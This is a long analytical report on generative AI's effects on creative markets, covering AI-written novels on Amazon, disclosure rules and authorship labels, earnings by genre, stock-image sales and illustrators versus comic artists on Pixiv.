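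Formula writers are more at risk of being wrongly accused of using AI by readers than by good detectors. Dibia found that some reviewers use "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing, without evidence about how the author wrote the book. Westenberg writes in *The AI writing witchhunt is idiotic* that a romance hero whose eyes darken with desire may be a cliché, but human authors used it long before chatbots did. An author who follows her genre's conventions closely may therefore have to defend herself more often than an experimental one.

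### Amazon's rules and human-authorship labels

Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text, images and translations when they publish or update a book. According to Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, text is AI-generated if an AI tool created it, even if the author then edited it heavily, so Hart's novels would have to be declared. If the author wrote the text and used AI to improve it, Amazon calls it "AI-assisted" and requires no declaration.

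Readers never see these declarations. They go only into Amazon's internal records and don't affect royalties or search ranking, according to ScribeCount, a service for self-published authors. *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026), by Entangled Text, which sells AI-writing software, found the same wording in 94 archived copies going back to September 2023, despite reports that Amazon tightened the rule in 2026.

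Amazon did tighten its limit on uploads. It capped new titles at three a day in 2023 and later at ten a week. Since 21 September 2026, authors can publish only two new titles a week in each format, such as ebook or paperback, as Holloway (2026) reported in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*. Hart's 18 books a month come to about four a week, twice the new limit. Someone who generates fifty novels a year isn't affected, since the cap allows 104. The rule restricts volume, regardless of whether a person wrote the books or how closely they follow a formula. Kobo, a rival ebook shop, goes further and rejects 45% of the titles that people try to upload.

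Some organisations label human work instead. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, runs a scheme called Human Authored. In November 2026 the Writers' Union of Canada opened the label to its nearly 3,000 members, who may use AI for research or outlining but not to write the text, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). Belgian publishers are considering a similar mark. Austrian publishers rejected an "AI-free" sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires disclosure.

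The Austrians have a point, because many people besides the author work on a book. The A.V. Club's *Read This* summarises complaints from bestselling authors that their publishers use AI for marketing, in one case attributing invented quotations to the author's novel. A book can therefore have human-written text, an AI-written blurb and, as Ilona Andrews discovered, an AI cover that nobody admitted to.

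MyBibliotheca, a small book site, now shows readers an "AI disclosed" mark and a list of what the author used AI for, such as the cover, the editing or the story itself (*Disclosing AI on ARC and The Commons*, 2026). The site also warns that nobody has verified the author's answers.

Authors have good reason not to volunteer that they used AI. One memoirist wrote in Fortune (2026) that reviewers who knew she had used AI praised her book, but agents and publishers lost interest as soon as she explained how she had used it. If disclosure loses an author a contract, voluntary labels put honest authors at a disadvantage to those who hide their use of AI.

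### Whom a label would protect

In the earlier example of a subscription service, adding a fifth, equally popular book cut the other four authors' earnings from $250 to $200 each. Suppose the fifth book is AI-written and labeled as such, and that subscribers therefore read less of it and divide that time evenly among the other four.

| Effect of the label on the AI book | AI author earns | Each human author earns |
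|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $200 |
| 6% fewer pages read | $188 | $203 |
| 40% fewer pages read | $120 | $220 |

The 6% figure comes from assuming that reading falls as much as ratings did in Raj, Berg and Seamans's experiments, and the 40% figure from assuming that it falls as much as Kickstarter pledges did. Even the larger effect restores only $20 of the $50 that each human author lost. A label would do more good if it deterred people from publishing AI books at all, but generating a novel costs so little that many could still profit despite lower sales.

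In principle, unknown authors have the most to gain from a reliable label, including the formula writers who compete most directly with AI books. Wolfe's fans already have an opinion about who wrote *Daggermouth*, but a reader looking at an unfamiliar romance has only the cover and a sample to go on, so she would learn a lot from the label.

Voluntary labels probably favour established authors. Many self-published novelists don't belong to the organisations that offer the labels, and no test can prove that a person wrote every sentence, so readers have to take the author's word for it. They have more reason to believe an author who could lose a readership built over twenty years than one using a month-old pen name that is easy to abandon. As certified books become more common, readers may even suspect honest newcomers who have no certificate.

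A compulsory label that buyers could see, backed by a detector good enough to catch some of the lies, would do more for unknown writers. Its effect would still depend on whether their readers care. People who read several romances a week and accept books that aren't quite what they wanted might also be the least bothered by an AI label. If so, formula writers would gain less from it than literary novelists. None of these experiments focused on habitual romance readers. Amazon could test this by showing the AI declarations it already collects to a random half of its customers and comparing what the two groups buy and finish.

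## AI-written books on Amazon: sales, earnings and differences between genres

Without Amazon's records, researchers have to estimate how well AI books sell and how they affect other authors' earnings. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured what self-published novels earned. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (latest revision 2026), Reimers and Waldfogel counted new ebooks of every kind and estimated how much people read them. Both studies found large numbers of AI books, most of which attract few readers. Their findings on human authors seem to conflict, because Chakrabarty and colleagues found novels without AI text earning less per title, while Reimers and Waldfogel found established authors publishing more.

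### Fourteen thousand novels and ten million ebooks

Chakrabarty and colleagues started with all genre fiction self-published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They dropped titles whose sales rank never got better than 1.5 million, since these hardly sold, and drew a random sample from the rest. They obtained 14,419 books by buying them, borrowing them from libraries or asking the authors for files. They ran Pangram on every chapter and matched each book to its daily sales up to 29 June 2026. Revenue here is copies sold multiplied by the price the customer paid, before Amazon takes its share.

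Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's search page to count new English-language ebooks in 30 categories, from romance to test preparation, for each month from 2020 to 2025, and found about ten million. They had no sales figures, so they counted customer ratings instead and adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. In an older set of Amazon ebooks, the correlation between ratings and sales reached about 0.6 by seven months after release, which makes ratings a usable but rough substitute. To find AI books, they ran the detector Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 random titles and counted a book as AI if Pangram didn't label its preview fully human.

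Reimers and Waldfogel therefore count a novel as an AI book if a chatbot wrote the first chapter and humans wrote the other forty, while Chakrabarty and colleagues, who use a 25% threshold, would class its AI text as only "light". Reimers and Waldfogel would probably miss a novel in which a human wrote the first chapter and AI wrote the rest.

The two studies report such different amounts of AI partly because their definitions differ. Reimers and Waldfogel's May 2026 revision puts the AI share of 2025 releases at 52.7%, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues found substantial AI text in 20.0% of the novels they studied and light AI text in another 17.1%. Chakrabarty and colleagues' figures also cover a longer period and exclude nonfiction and books that almost nobody bought.

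Monthly releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in the early 2020s to over 300,000 in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel checked the detector against this growth by asking what share of books would be AI if AI accounted for every release above the 2022 level. In 2022 the average month had about 107,000 releases, so in a month with 300,000 the share would be

(300,000 − 107,000) ÷ 300,000 = 64%

Pangram's figure for late 2025 was also a little over 60%. This agreement makes it unlikely that Pangram is badly wrong overall, though it doesn't show that the detector is right about any single book.

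AI books increased the total number of releases, while the number of books without detected AI hardly fell. Applying the May revision's AI shares to its yearly totals gives about 1.35 million such books in 2023, 1.22 million in 2024 and 1.45 million in 2025, compared with 1.29 million releases of all kinds in 2022.

The surge in new books was also mostly limited to Amazon. Reimers and Waldfogel found no similar surge in American copyright registrations, and the number of new ISBNs, the identifying numbers that publishers buy for their books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Amazon's free upload page seems to have mattered a good deal. Authors who send manuscripts to publishers had the same access to language models, but editors can take on only so many books.

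### What AI books sell

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared sales during each book's launch, which they defined as any preorders plus the first 90 days or so on sale.

| AI text in the book | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with substantial AI text made up 10.5% of the best-selling 5% of titles, about half their share of the whole sample. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* that nearly 1,000 of the novels were more than 90% AI-generated.

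The launch figures are averages over more than three years, and AI books sold far more by the end of that period than at the start. Among books released since January 2023, their share of copies sold per quarter rose from 0.2% in early 2023 to 17.5% in early 2026 and 20.3% in the following quarter. Their share of everything that self-published novelists sell must be smaller, because readers also buy older novels, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT.

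A few of these books made a lot of money. The most successful brought in $642,644 from 80,431 copies in its first year, and eight titles under one pen name brought in $1.7 million. Among authors whom Chakrabarty and colleagues could follow for a full year after their first AI book, the fifteen highest-earning bylines accounted for 35% of the revenue but only 7% of the titles. By contrast, Krass reports in *AI-Assisted Writing* that Bill Johns has 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, and that some have never sold a copy. The top earners evidently didn't succeed by publishing hundreds of books, though the sample may include only some of each author's titles.

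AI books did worse in Reimers and Waldfogel's wider sample, with about 6 ratings each on average, compared with 83 for other books. Some of the gap arises because AI books are newer and concentrated in different categories. But Reimers and Waldfogel project that AI books would still get about 61% fewer ratings over their first six years than other books from the same category and month.

Weak writers may be more likely than good ones to use AI. To test this, Reimers and Waldfogel compared books that the same author wrote with and without AI. In 2025, AI books had about 78% fewer ratings than other books overall, but only about 29% fewer than other books by the same author. Most of the gap therefore reflects differences between authors who use AI and those who don't.

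### Why 46% exaggerates the fall in earnings

The most quoted result of Chakrabarty and colleagues' study compares the first quarter of 2023 with the first quarter of 2026. Over that time, the number of titles selling at least one copy in the quarter grew 19.2-fold and revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling title therefore fell to

8.91 ÷ 19.21 = 0.46

or 46% of its initial level. (Rogelberg describes this as a drop in revenue per book sold, but revenue per copy went up, because copies sold grew only 7.3-fold. The drop is in revenue per title.)

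Much of this fall of more than half could have happened without any AI. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so in the first quarter every book on sale was new. By early 2026 it held thirteen quarters' worth of releases, most of them well past the launch period, when novels usually sell best. Even if authors had published at a constant rate, the number of titles would have grown 13-fold.

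Suppose 100 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $250 in every later quarter.

| | First quarter | Thirteenth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Titles on sale | 100 | 1,300 |
| Revenue from new titles | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Revenue from older titles | $0 | $300,000 |
| Revenue per title | $1,000 | $308 |

In the example, revenue per title drops by 69%, although every author earns exactly what an author with a book of the same age earned three years before. The real fall was smaller, at 54%. A different pattern of ageing would give a different number, so the example shows only that the 46% figure can't measure dilution, not that there is none.

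Revenue rose by about 10% in the quarter after March 2026, even though the sample includes no books released after that month and revenue from the existing books should have fallen as they aged. Something besides new releases, perhaps a seasonal change in reading, must also affect the quarterly totals.

### The first 90 days

Differences in the books' ages don't distort the launch figures, because every book is measured at the same point after its release. Chakrabarty and colleagues averaged launch revenue over all titles that sold at least one copy.

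| Year of release | All books | No AI text | Substantial AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $20,134 | $23,877 | $5,776 |
| 2024 | $22,076 | $24,316 | $11,135 |
| 2025 | $17,312 | $19,739 | $11,576 |
| January to March 2026 | $13,176 | $15,524 | $11,487 |

Books with no AI text earned 17.3% less in 2025 than in 2023, a much smaller and more believable fall than 54%. The fall wasn't steady, since earnings rose in 2024 for books with and without AI. The 2026 figures look worse still, but they cover only books released in the winter.

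Copies sold per title fell by 27%, but human authors did not cut their prices in response to the influx of cheap AI novels. Revenue per copy rose from $4.52 to $5.14, when a price war should have lowered it.

Median launch revenue for books with no AI text fell by only 4.6%, so the typical book was hardly affected. The larger fall in the average therefore comes mostly from books that sell better than the median. A handful of huge bestsellers doesn't explain it, because the average still falls by 16.3% after capping the most extreme values at each end. The writers who lost most seem to be those who do well but aren't stars, and they probably include many people who write fiction for a living.

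Average earnings across all books fell partly because AI books, which earn less than others, more than doubled their share of selling titles between 2023 and 2025. That shift would have lowered the overall average by about $2,700 even if each kind of book had kept earning the same. It can't explain the fall in earnings among books with no AI text.

But if some successful novelists started using AI in 2024, moving their books out of the no-AI group could have lowered its average without anyone earning less. Reimers and Waldfogel provide some evidence against this explanation. Among authors who had published before 2023, the more successful ones were less likely to use AI afterwards. If the same was true of the novelists in the sample, those who left the no-AI group were mostly weak sellers, and their departure should have raised its average.

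Undetected AI books could also drag down the no-AI average. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated how many there would have to be if human authors' earnings hadn't changed at all. Assuming that the missed books earned as much as other AI books, the share of the 2025 group that would have to be AI is

(23,877 − 19,739) ÷ (23,877 − 11,576) = 34%

Even if the AI books that Pangram missed earned nothing, the share would have to be 17%. Pangram's maker reports that the detector misses about one AI text in 700. The imitation experiments showed that it misses nearly everything fine-tuned models write, but it's hard to believe that a third of apparently human novelists were fine-tuning models in 2025.

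The sales figures raise more doubt. One of the five largest trade publishers supplied them under an agreement that bars Chakrabarty and colleagues from releasing them, so outsiders can't check the results. Large publishers compete with self-published authors and would benefit in court from evidence that AI books do harm. These interests aren't evidence that the publisher altered the figures, but they make a second source desirable.

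The figures are also surprisingly high. Books with no AI text sold an average of 5,282 copies during their launch in 2023. The AI books averaged about 4,200 in their first year, whereas Coral Hart reported about 250 for each of her 2025 romances. Bestsellers raise both averages, and the sample excludes books that hardly sell. Even allowing for that, either the sample leans towards successful titles or the publisher's figures count something besides ordinary purchases, such as Kindle Unlimited loans.

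### Why authors may publish more and earn less

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that authors who were active before language models now release more books, while their output of books without AI has stayed stable, so the extra books contain AI. In their May revision, Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that AI "has not displaced" these authors, but the phrase is missing from the latest abstract.

For this analysis, Reimers and Waldfogel collected every title in eight narrow categories, among them romantic fantasy, mysteries with female detectives and American travel. They took authors who had published their first book between 2010 and 2022 and estimated

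ln(nₜᵥ) = ωₜ + μₐ + εₜᵥ

where nₜᵥ is the number of books released in month t by all authors who started in month v. The term μₐ allows for how output changes as careers get longer, εₜᵥ is random variation, and ωₜ is what remains for each calendar month. That remainder was flat until the middle of 2023 and rose from 2024.

This is evidence against crowding out, but it doesn't show what happened to authors' incomes. A novelist who released two books a year in 2023 and made $10,000 from each earned $20,000. If her earnings per book fall by 17.3%, as average launch revenue did, she earns $16,540. To make up the difference, she has to write 2.4 books a year, or 21% more. This may not bother her much if a chatbot makes the extra writing easy, but an author who refuses to use one has to find more time to write.

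The equation also adds up the output of all authors who started in the same month. If one author quits and another doubles her output with a chatbot, the total doesn't change. Individual authors could therefore have been crowded out without it showing up in the group total.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tracked individual pen names and found a smaller increase in output than Hart's example suggests. Of the 824 pen names that released at least one book with substantial AI text, only 38% published faster afterwards. The 374 that already had a book in the sample averaged about 0.31 titles a month both before and after. Output rose for three quarters of the 385 that kept releasing AI books, but that group excludes everyone who tried AI once and gave up. The study also sampled titles, so it doesn't capture each author's full output.

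Chakrabarty and colleagues' rankings suggest that human newcomers may have lost more than established bestsellers. Every quarter, they listed the 25 best-ranked titles in their sample for each genre. In spring 2023, 44% of the books with no AI text on the previous quarter's lists were still there. The figure fell to 28% a year later but was back up to 53% in early 2026, so AI books don't seem to have been pushing bestsellers off the lists any faster. However, the share of newly listed titles with substantial AI text grew from 3% to 31%, and those places would otherwise have gone to other new arrivals.

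Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that an unknown author's book "might not even show" among Amazon's related titles because so many AI books match the same search terms. This plausibly explains why copies per title fell, and the crowding would affect any unknown author, formulaic or not. But he and his colleagues couldn't see search results, recommendations or advertising, so they have no direct evidence for this explanation.

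### What readers gained

A flood that is bad for authors could still be good for readers, who now have more to choose from. Economists measure this gain as consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated it with a model in which each reader picks a book or does something else. The surplus from a year's new books is proportional to

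ln[1 + (Σ exp(δⱼ / (1 − σ)))^(1−σ)]

where δⱼ is the average appeal of book j, estimated from its ratings, and σ runs from 0 to 1 according to how similar readers find the books.

If all books are equally appealing, the term in parentheses grows in proportion to N^(1−σ), where N is the number of books. Doubling the number of books doubles this term when σ is 0, increases it by 47% at Reimers and Waldfogel's main estimate of σ = 0.443, and increases it by only 19% when σ is 0.75. Readers gain less from a new romance the more it resembles those already on sale.

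The May 2026 revision compared each year's full set of releases with only the books in which Pangram found no AI. Including the AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. With other values of σ, the 2025 gain ranged from about 3% to 10%. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of the paper's first version, reported a gain of about 5% for 2023 to 2025 and 10% at the highest rate of release. However, that first version compared books from before and after ChatGPT without separating AI books from the rest. The latest revision says that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly".

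Even a 7% gain is small given that monthly releases tripled, and it applies only to the value of that year's new books. The model also leaves out the time readers spend getting past bad books to reach good ones. But the gain has grown every year as AI books have improved, and most of it comes from books of middling popularity. Reimers and Waldfogel compared categories and found that where releases grew faster, the top 200 books each month did not get better, but lower-ranked books did.

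Pooled estimates like these can hide differences between genres. If σ is higher for romances than for other novels, because readers find them more alike, AI romances would benefit readers less and take more sales from other romance authors. This would be the economic version of the forecast that AI replaces formula writers first, but Reimers and Waldfogel used a single σ for all genres.

### Travel guides before romances

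Across Amazon's 30 categories, AI did not spread first or most widely in formula fiction. The table ranks the categories by the share of their 2023 to 2025 releases in which Reimers and Waldfogel detected AI. It also compares the busiest month of 2025 with the busiest month of 2022.

| Category | Growth in monthly releases | AI share, ranked from highest of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 9.1-fold | 1st |
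| Computers and technology | 4.5-fold | 2nd |
| Business and money | 1.6-fold | 3rd |
| Sports and outdoors | 6.9-fold | 5th |
| Self-help | 5.3-fold | 7th |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 2.5-fold | 23rd |
| Mystery, thriller and suspense | 2.9-fold | 24th |
| Literature and fiction | 1.3-fold | 26th |
| Romance | 3.1-fold | 27th |

Only comics, children's books and books about LGBTQ+ subjects had a lower AI share than romance. Comics and children's books need pictures, which may have put some people off generating them.

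People who expect predictable work to be replaced first could answer that a travel guide is more formulaic than a romance, in its wording as well as its order. They would then keep their general claim but lose romance as the usual example. They would also have to account for buyers, who forgive fewer mistakes in a guide than in a novel. The share of books written by AI reflects what people upload, which depends on what is easy to generate, so it doesn't show what customers want once they have read the books.

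Romance releases grew much faster than those in literature and fiction, even though the two categories had similar AI shares. That fits the idea that formula attracts imitators, but leaves the low AI share unexplained. Some of the new romances may be by people who were drawn to the genre by its sales and wrote without AI. Others may have a human-written opening and AI text beyond the preview. The AI shares are also three-year averages, while growth compares single months, so the two don't have to match.

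In some kinds of nonfiction, AI may have replaced human writing instead of adding to it. About 10% fewer books on education and teaching were released in the busiest month of 2025 than in the busiest month of 2022. The category's AI share was above the median, so the number of education books written without AI must have fallen. Teachers may have stopped writing books, or they may have started writing them with a chatbot's help. Reimers and Waldfogel's count of established authors doesn't show which happened, because it covers only eight narrow categories, none of them in education.

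The nonfiction figures also vary with the detector. Rogelberg cites a report in which Originality.AI, which sells a rival to Pangram, flagged 63% of more than 2,000 recent books on religion. Reimers and Waldfogel ranked religion 20th of 30 categories for AI books. The report covers a later period, when AI books were more common, but Originality.AI's detector is the one that reversed its verdict on Antonio Bricio's novel.

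### Romance, thrillers and fantasy

Earnings are a better test than uploads of whether predictable writing is replaced first. The novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample are all sold on Amazon, so their genres can be compared. If formulaic writing puts authors at risk, romance authors should have lost the most income. The table shows average launch revenue for books with no AI text, and the share of the top 25 places held by books with substantial AI text in the first quarter of 2026.

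| Genre | 2023 | 2025 | Change | AI share of top places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and contemporary fiction | $35,349 | $22,052 | −37.6% | 21.8% |
| Mystery, thriller and crime | $20,079 | $12,638 | −37.1% | 33.5% |
| Fantasy and adventure romance | $18,694 | $11,970 | −36.0% | 20.3% |
| Crime and suspense romance | $35,514 | $22,989 | −35.3% | 24.3% |
| Sports romance | $33,618 | $27,081 | −19.4% | 12.6% |
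| General romance | $24,400 | $22,407 | −8.2% | 15.7% |
| Science fiction, adventure and dystopian | $20,699 | $19,826 | −4.2% | 15.7% |
| Fantasy, supernatural and horror | $14,128 | $19,098 | +35.2% | 5.8% |

The losses were close to the opposite of the forecast that predictable writing would be replaced first. General and contemporary fiction lost the most, and it is the loosest of the eight categories. It includes women's fiction, historical and literary novels, young adult books and humour, which have no common plot. General romance, which includes small-town and billionaire love stories and is probably the most formulaic of the eight, lost less than a quarter as much.

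The fall also varies among the four kinds of romance, from 8% to 36%. Readers can expect the couple to end up together in all of them, whether the hero is a vet, a hockey player or a mafia boss, so the shared ending can't explain the variation.

The forecast fits the data better if the four kinds of romance are combined and compared with the other four genres. Weighted by the number of titles in each genre, the average fall is about 21% for romance and 8% for the others. But the difference depends entirely on the fantasy and horror group. Without it, the average fall for the other genres is 33%, which is larger than the fall for romance.

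A genre's share of AI books is a much better guide to its losses than how formulaic it is. In each of the four genres where AI books held more than a fifth of the top places, books with no AI text lost between 35% and 38%. In the other genres, they lost less than 20% or gained. Part of this link arises because each list has only 25 places, so AI books take more of them if other books sell badly for any reason. The ranking of genres by AI share also changed quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, AI books took 39% of the top places in science fiction and 22% in fantasy and horror, though Chakrabarty and colleagues treat these last figures as noisy.

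The results for the small genres are less reliable. The sample contains only 442 science fiction titles, or about 140 for each year of releases. A single novel that brought in $600,000 at launch would raise a year's average by more than $4,000, enough to turn a 4% fall into a rise or a much steeper fall, depending on the year it came out.

General-fiction authors lost more income than romance authors, which suggests that the losses depend more on how easily newcomers can publish in a genre than on how formulaic it is. But fantasy is just as open to newcomers, and its authors earned more than before. An open market may let in large numbers of AI-written books without determining which genres they enter.

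It is unclear why general romance held up so well. Its readers read a great many books, so they may have had more room for new ones than thriller readers did. They may also be more loyal to authors they know. In either case, the reading habits that make a genre easy to supply with imitations would also protect its existing authors.

### Fashions and Kindle Unlimited

Chakrabarty and colleagues treat fantasy and horror, the genre AI reached last and least, as evidence that AI caused the losses elsewhere. They argue that a slump across the whole market would have hit fantasy too. This rules out a market-wide slump, but not a change in readers' tastes, which can affect one genre at a time.

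The fantasy group includes LitRPG, in which characters gain powers and levels as they would in a computer game. A craze for LitRPG could have raised the group's earnings by a third with or without AI. A craze for magic in general should also have helped romantic fantasy, which the study puts in a different group, but earnings there fell by 36%. That rules out a general craze, unless so many new romantic fantasies came out that they absorbed the extra demand.

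Sports romance may show the reverse. Average launch revenue for all its titles, including those with AI text, was $45,983 in 2023 and half that in 2025. Books with some AI text must have earned more than the rest in 2023, which is unusual. A few hits would explain this in such a small genre. If hockey romance was popular in 2023 and then became less so, earnings would have dropped even without AI-generated novels.

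Changes in fashion can also distort the comparison between genres because people who generate books choose which genres to enter. If they copy last year's bestsellers, they'll enter each genre as its popularity fades, and AI books will be most common where human authors were losing money anyway. If they spot rising genres early, the comparison will understate the harm AI books do. A measure of reader demand separate from sales would help to settle this, but neither study has one.

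Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared genres where many titles are in Kindle Unlimited with genres where few are. Books with no AI text outsold AI books in both groups, but their lead in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the genres with many Kindle Unlimited titles. This fits the suggestion that subscribers are more willing to try an unknown author. However, the comparison covers only six genres, after the two in the middle were left out, and those six differ in many ways besides how readers pay. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't present the smaller lead as an effect of the subscription.

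The subscription could even account for some of the apparent loss of income, because the sales data don't separate loans from purchases. If loans are missing from the data, a reader who switches from buying romances to borrowing them disappears from the figures, though the authors are still paid for the pages she reads. Price-conscious readers are the most likely to switch, so the remaining buyers would pay more per copy on average. Books with no AI text fit this pattern, selling 27% fewer copies at a 14% higher average price. Amazon's payments to subscription authors have also been growing.

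If the figures do include loans, the fall in copies means each title did lose readers. The revenue totals would also be too high, because they value every loan at the book's full price.

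## Illustrators and stock images: which pictures were replaced

Pictures offer better comparisons than book genres do, because romance and fantasy differ in too many ways for their sales to show what makes a work easy to replace. One large image site allowed AI images in only some categories. On another, the same community of artists posts both single illustrations and comics.

### A marketplace with and without AI images

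Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license instead of hiring a photographer. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a site that offers nearly half a billion images and videos. In December 2022 the site announced that it would allow AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Sellers had to label the images as AI and, mainly because of copyright, couldn't offer them as pictures of real brands. AI images might therefore appear in a search for "tennis ball" but not for "Starbucks".

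Goldberg and Lam treated 1,841 search terms as separate markets, 395 of them for brands. They used the brand markets as the unaffected group in a difference-in-differences comparison. The brand and other markets had moved together before the announcement. The comparison would exaggerate the losses if photographers switched from photographing tennis balls to photographing coffee shops. Goldberg and Lam therefore repeated the analysis with more weight on the brand markets whose pictures least resembled the ordinary ones, and the results were largely the same.

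Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates.

| Change caused by allowing AI | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images of all kinds | +119% | +136% |
| New human-made images | −20% | −15% |
| Sellers of human-made images | −22% | −29% |
| Sales of all images | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 regressions use logarithms, so a coefficient β means a proportional change of e^β − 1. For all new images, β was 0.786, a rise of 119%. Stanford's article on the study, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), reports 78% because it treats the coefficient as a percentage.

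Every image on the site costs the same. Buyers pay a monthly fee for a set number of images, and the seller gets 33% of the price per image, or about $1 if a $30 plan covers ten. Buyers who chose an AI image therefore saved no money, and they knew from the label that it was AI-generated. This is stronger evidence that buyers accept AI work than anything from the book market, where readers seldom know whether AI was used. But many buyers of stock images presumably care little who made them, and they don't follow stock photographers the way romance readers follow novelists.

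Human sellers lost sales partly because they offered fewer images, but each image was also less likely to sell. In the 2025 version, the share of new human-made images that sold fell by 5.6 percentage points, from about 24% in the ordinary markets before the change. In the 2026 estimates, uploads of human-made images fell by 15% and the number of people uploading them fell by 29%. This suggests that the remaining sellers each uploaded about a fifth more images than before, for nearly the same sales per person. Some of the 29% may have switched to AI, since the count covers only people who uploaded human-made images in a given month.

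The growth in total sales is less certain than the human sellers' losses. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how often, so they assumed that any sale came in the first month. When they spread sales over later months, the rise in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%, while sales of human-made images still fell by about a third. More downloads under a subscription also don't necessarily bring in more money. *The Silent Collapse*, from the picture agency trade body CEPIC, notes that Getty Images earned 4.5% less from its creative pictures in 2024, although that fall could have other causes.

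Average quality rose by 10% overall and by 2% among human-made images. Goldberg thinks weaker human sellers left. However, the 2025 version used a model trained on earlier sales to estimate "quality" as how likely an image would have been to sell before AI arrived, so a picture could score well by looking like past successes.

The findings on variety changed between versions. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam concluded that AI had widened the range of images. By 2026 Goldberg was reporting that AI images cluster heavily in one part of that range, while human sellers have moved into niches. Both findings can be true if AI images differ from the older photographs but closely resemble one another, as AI short stories do.

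### Common subjects and pictures of people

If models replace whatever is most plentiful, sellers of common subjects should have lost the most. Goldberg and Lam split their markets at the median size of 374 images. The conversions below use their coefficients.

| Type of market | All new images | New human-made images |
|---|---|---|
| Small | +163% | −13% |
| Large | +85% | −25% |
| Mostly pictures without people | +87% | −23% |
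| Mostly pictures of people | +145% | −17% |

Sales of human-made images also fell further in large markets, by 38% compared with 23% in small ones, which gives some support to the idea that ordinary, plentiful work is at greater risk. But the total number of images grew fastest in the small markets, so unusual subjects were not especially hard for models to produce. Goldberg and Lam warn that niche markets are especially at risk, because AI could eventually supply nearly everything in them.

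In both halves of the table, the markets that grew more lost fewer human-made images. Among the novels on Amazon, by contrast, authors lost most in the genres with the most successful AI books. Goldberg and Lam suggest that legal rules protected some photographers. A seller needs a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, and that is easier to get when the picture shows a real model than when a generated face happens to resemble someone. But the difference between pictures with and without people is small enough that chance could explain it.

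### Single pictures and comics on Pixiv

Pixiv is the world's largest site for art in the style of anime and manga (Japanese animation and comics). On 3 October 2022, NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-assisted writing, launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) followed about 735,000 artists who had posted before the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of them switched to posting mostly AI pictures. Newcomers made nearly 90% of the AI content, and those who used AI to illustrate posted about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator. This fits the rival explanation, which predicts an influx of newcomers who can produce pictures inexpensively.

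Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists before and after the launch. The figures below measure the illustrators' losses relative to the comic artists, so they can't show how comic artists would have done without AI.

| Group of illustrators | Change in monthly uploads |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| Those who linked to sites selling their work | −14.3% |
| The most productive 1% | about −15% |
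| The least productive half | about +7% |

The people who posted most, and those trying to earn money, cut back the most. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped the least productive half, for instance by providing first sketches for the artists to finish themselves.

Viewers can bookmark pictures, and each bookmark is dated. After the launch, illustrations gained between 28.5% and 32.4% fewer bookmarks than if they had kept pace with comics. Artists on Pixiv earn money by turning viewers into subscribers or customers, so this loss probably matters more to them than the drop in uploads. Kim and colleagues had no data on artists' earnings, and their data end in March 2023, six months after the launch.

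The losses also varied by franchise. For each of the larger ones, such as Pokémon or the video game *Genshin Impact*, Kim and colleagues divided the number of AI illustrations that newcomers posted each month after the launch by the number of illustrations that everyone had posted each month before it. A score of 0.5 means one new AI picture for every two that the franchise used to attract. The slope for bookmarks was −1.204 on a logarithmic scale, so compared with a franchise that scored zero, illustrations in this one lost a further

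1 − e^(−1.204 × 0.5) = 45%

of their bookmarks. The same calculation for uploads gives about 7%, and that slope could be chance (p = 0.075). Viewers' attention clearly moved where the AI pictures were, but the evidence that artists stopped drawing those characters is weaker. The illustrators most exposed to AI did start working on slightly more franchises and used fewer of the tags that AI users favoured.

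### Why a sequence is harder to copy

An illustrator and a comic artist who both draw Pikachu share a character, a style, a website and much of their audience. Kim and colleagues also controlled for monthly changes in each franchise's popularity. No comparison between romance and literary fiction holds this much constant, so the study provides unusually direct evidence about what makes work vulnerable to copying.

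Formula doesn't explain the difference well. A comic's plot may follow a pattern as strict as a romance novel's, while a single portrait has no plot. If following a plot formula made work vulnerable, comics should have suffered at least as much as illustrations.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to consistency. They asked NovelAI twice for the anime character Hitori Goto playing the guitar in a business suit. Either picture would work as an illustration on its own, but the guitar straps and the shirt buttons didn't match. On consecutive pages of a comic, readers would see her clothes change for no reason.

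Suppose a comic has 20 panels, and each must match a reference drawing of the heroine. If the model gets her right 5% of the time, the user needs about 20 attempts per panel, or 400 in all. At 95%, the total falls to about 21. Keeping a character consistent therefore becomes less of a barrier as models improve, long before they are perfect, provided that someone checks each panel.

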